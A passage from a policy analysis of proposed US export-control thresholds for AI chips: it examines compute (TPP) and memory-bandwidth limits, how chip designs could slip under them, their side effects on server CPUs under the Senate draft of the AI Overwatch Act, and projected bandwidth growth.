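If BIS adopted the TPP limits of 12,000 and 1,600 and the bandwidth limit of 2,000 GB/s, a designer could split the work between two uncontrolled chips. The first could have a TPP of 11,900 and a bandwidth of 1,900 GB/s. At peak rates, it would read a 2,000-token prompt for a 70-billion-weight model in 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.14 for an H200. The second could have a TPP of only 1,500 but the H200's bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Ignoring the stored data for each conversation, it would write answers as fast as an H200 for up to about 19 users at once. The first chip would have to send that stored data to the second.

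AI companies already divide the work this way. In 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long prompts that uses graphics memory instead of HBM. Its TPP would have been far above 12,000, but a smaller version could fit under the limits.

A chip could also escape a test of DRAM bandwidth by not using DRAM. Groq's first AI chip has a TPP of 6,000 and keeps a model's weights in 230 megabytes of memory on the die, which it can read at 80,000 GB/s. Its DRAM bandwidth is zero, so the test would miss it, although a company needs hundreds of these chips to hold a large model. BIS couldn't fix this by counting on-chip bandwidth, because CPUs have a lot of that too. The 128 cores of a 6980P, running at 2 GHz, would read more than 16,000 GB/s if each read 64 bytes per cycle from its cache.

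Nvidia has already designed a chip to fit just under a bandwidth limit. Reuters reported in 2025 that the RTX 6000D, a GPU Nvidia was preparing for China, had 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 2 GB/s below the limit reported that April.

A CPU's memory bandwidth also depends on which modules are installed, and owners can often change them. The 6980P has 845 GB/s of bandwidth with the fastest modules it supports, but 614 GB/s with ordinary DDR5 modules. BIS would probably count the highest speed the maker advertises, as it does for arithmetic. A maker could then advertise a lower speed for chips sold in China, and BIS would have to decide whether a firmware limit was good enough.

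### The Senate draft and the case for bandwidth limits

Supporters of bandwidth limits are mainly concerned with chips like the H20. Feith argues that the H20's memory bandwidth makes it useful for running AI models at scale, and he wants Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act. BIS gave a similar reason for controlling HBM, which it said provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. For AI chips this is a good argument, because a limit on compute alone allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip that could generate text faster than an H100.

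The Senate draft of the act treats bandwidth as sufficient by itself. It covers any data-centre processor with 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 of interconnect bandwidth or 1,700 in total, whatever its TPP. If Congress uses the definitions that BIS published in January, these limits would have a large effect on CPUs:

- The Xeon 6980P would exceed the interconnect limit and, with about 2,475 GB/s in total, the combined limit.
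- Vera would exceed the interconnect limit through its 1,800 GB/s link to other Nvidia chips.
- AMD's Venice, which has no matrix engine, would exceed the memory limit, since AMD advertises 1.6 terabytes per second.
- AMD's older EPYC 9965 would be just under the combined limit, with about 1,640 GB/s.

To avoid these limits, Intel would have to remove memory channels or PCIe lanes, which customers need for databases and storage. Turning off AMX would not help. The act could therefore affect more CPUs through its bandwidth limits than through TPP, starting as soon as it took effect.

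The drafters probably took the limits from the H20 notice without checking them against CPUs. They could fix most of the problem by also requiring a TPP of at least 1,600, which would exempt Vera and, at clock speeds below about 3 GHz, Venice. To exempt the 6980P, they would also have to raise or drop the interconnect and combined limits. The final text may change these limits.

The main case against bandwidth limits is that Nvidia got around BIS's 600 GB/s condition within months. Nvidia could free a chip just by reducing its bandwidth, because BIS controlled only chips that met both the bandwidth and compute conditions. Under the Senate's structure, bandwidth alone is enough to bring a chip under control, so a designer has to reduce bandwidth and also stay below the compute limit. This makes the Senate's structure harder to get around than BIS's two-part test, but also much worse for CPUs.

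CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, raises a separate objection about enforcement, calling the safeguards in the January policy almost entirely unenforceable. It also calculates that the 50 percent cap would allow China to buy almost 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. These are good reasons to doubt promises about customers and supply, but they don't count much against bandwidth as a measure, because a laboratory can test a chip's memory speed but not how a customer will use the chip.

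### How long would the gap last?

Memory bandwidth separates CPUs from AI chips less clearly each year. In early 2023, Intel's top Xeons had eight channels of ordinary DDR5 memory, with a total bandwidth of 307 GB/s. Intel's 6980P raised this to 845 GB/s in 2024, and AMD's Venice has about 1,640 GB/s. That is a 5.3-fold increase in less than four years, or roughly 54 percent a year. If that growth continued, server CPUs would pass 2,000 GB/s in 2027, 3,000 GB/s in 2028 and the H20's 4,000 GB/s around the start of 2029.

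Growth in CPU memory bandwidth will probably slow. Part of the increase came from doubling memory channels from eight to sixteen, and adding more takes a larger socket and more wiring. Manufacturers also introduced modules that read from two groups of memory chips at once, which is how the 6980P reaches its top speed. The next memory standard, DDR6, should reach about 17,600 million transfers a second. Sixteen channels at that speed would give 2,250 GB/s, which is above a limit of 2,000 GB/s but well below 3,000 GB/s. A limit of 3,000 GB/s could therefore keep CPUs with ordinary memory modules outside the controls into the 2030s, although it would immediately exempt the A100.

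CPUs with stacked memory (HBM) could pass either limit much sooner. Each of the four AMD processors in a Microsoft HBv5 machine has a measured bandwidth of about 1,750 GB/s. The theoretical peak, which BIS would presumably count, is probably much higher. These processors are rare and expensive, so a control on them would affect few ordinary servers.

AI chips' memory is getting faster too. Nvidia advertises about 22,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth for its Rubin GPU, more than thirteen times Venice's. BIS could therefore raise the memory limit as CPUs improved and still cover the newest AI chips, but each increase would bring the limit closer to a level that exempts the H20.

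The bandwidth of CPU links is growing just as fast, which makes an interconnect test even less useful. Each generation of PCIe has roughly doubled the speed of a lane, and 96 lanes of PCIe 6 carry about 1,536 GB/s. CXL, a standard that runs over the same wires, lets a CPU use memory in another part of the server or in a separate box. Under BIS's definitions, an exporter could count this memory traffic as interconnect and keep the chip's DRAM figure lower. A combined limit would prevent this, but it would also count the PCIe lanes that CPUs use for drives and network cards.

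NVLink-C2C, which connects Nvidia's CPUs to its GPUs, doubled from 900 GB/s in the previous generation to 1,800 GB/s in Vera. UALink, an open alternative for connecting AI chips, carries about 100 GB/s in each direction over four lanes, so eight such connections would add about 1,600 GB/s in total to a CPU. In September 2025, Intel agreed to build Xeon data-centre CPUs for Nvidia with NVLink, the same kind of link used by the GPUs they will sit beside.
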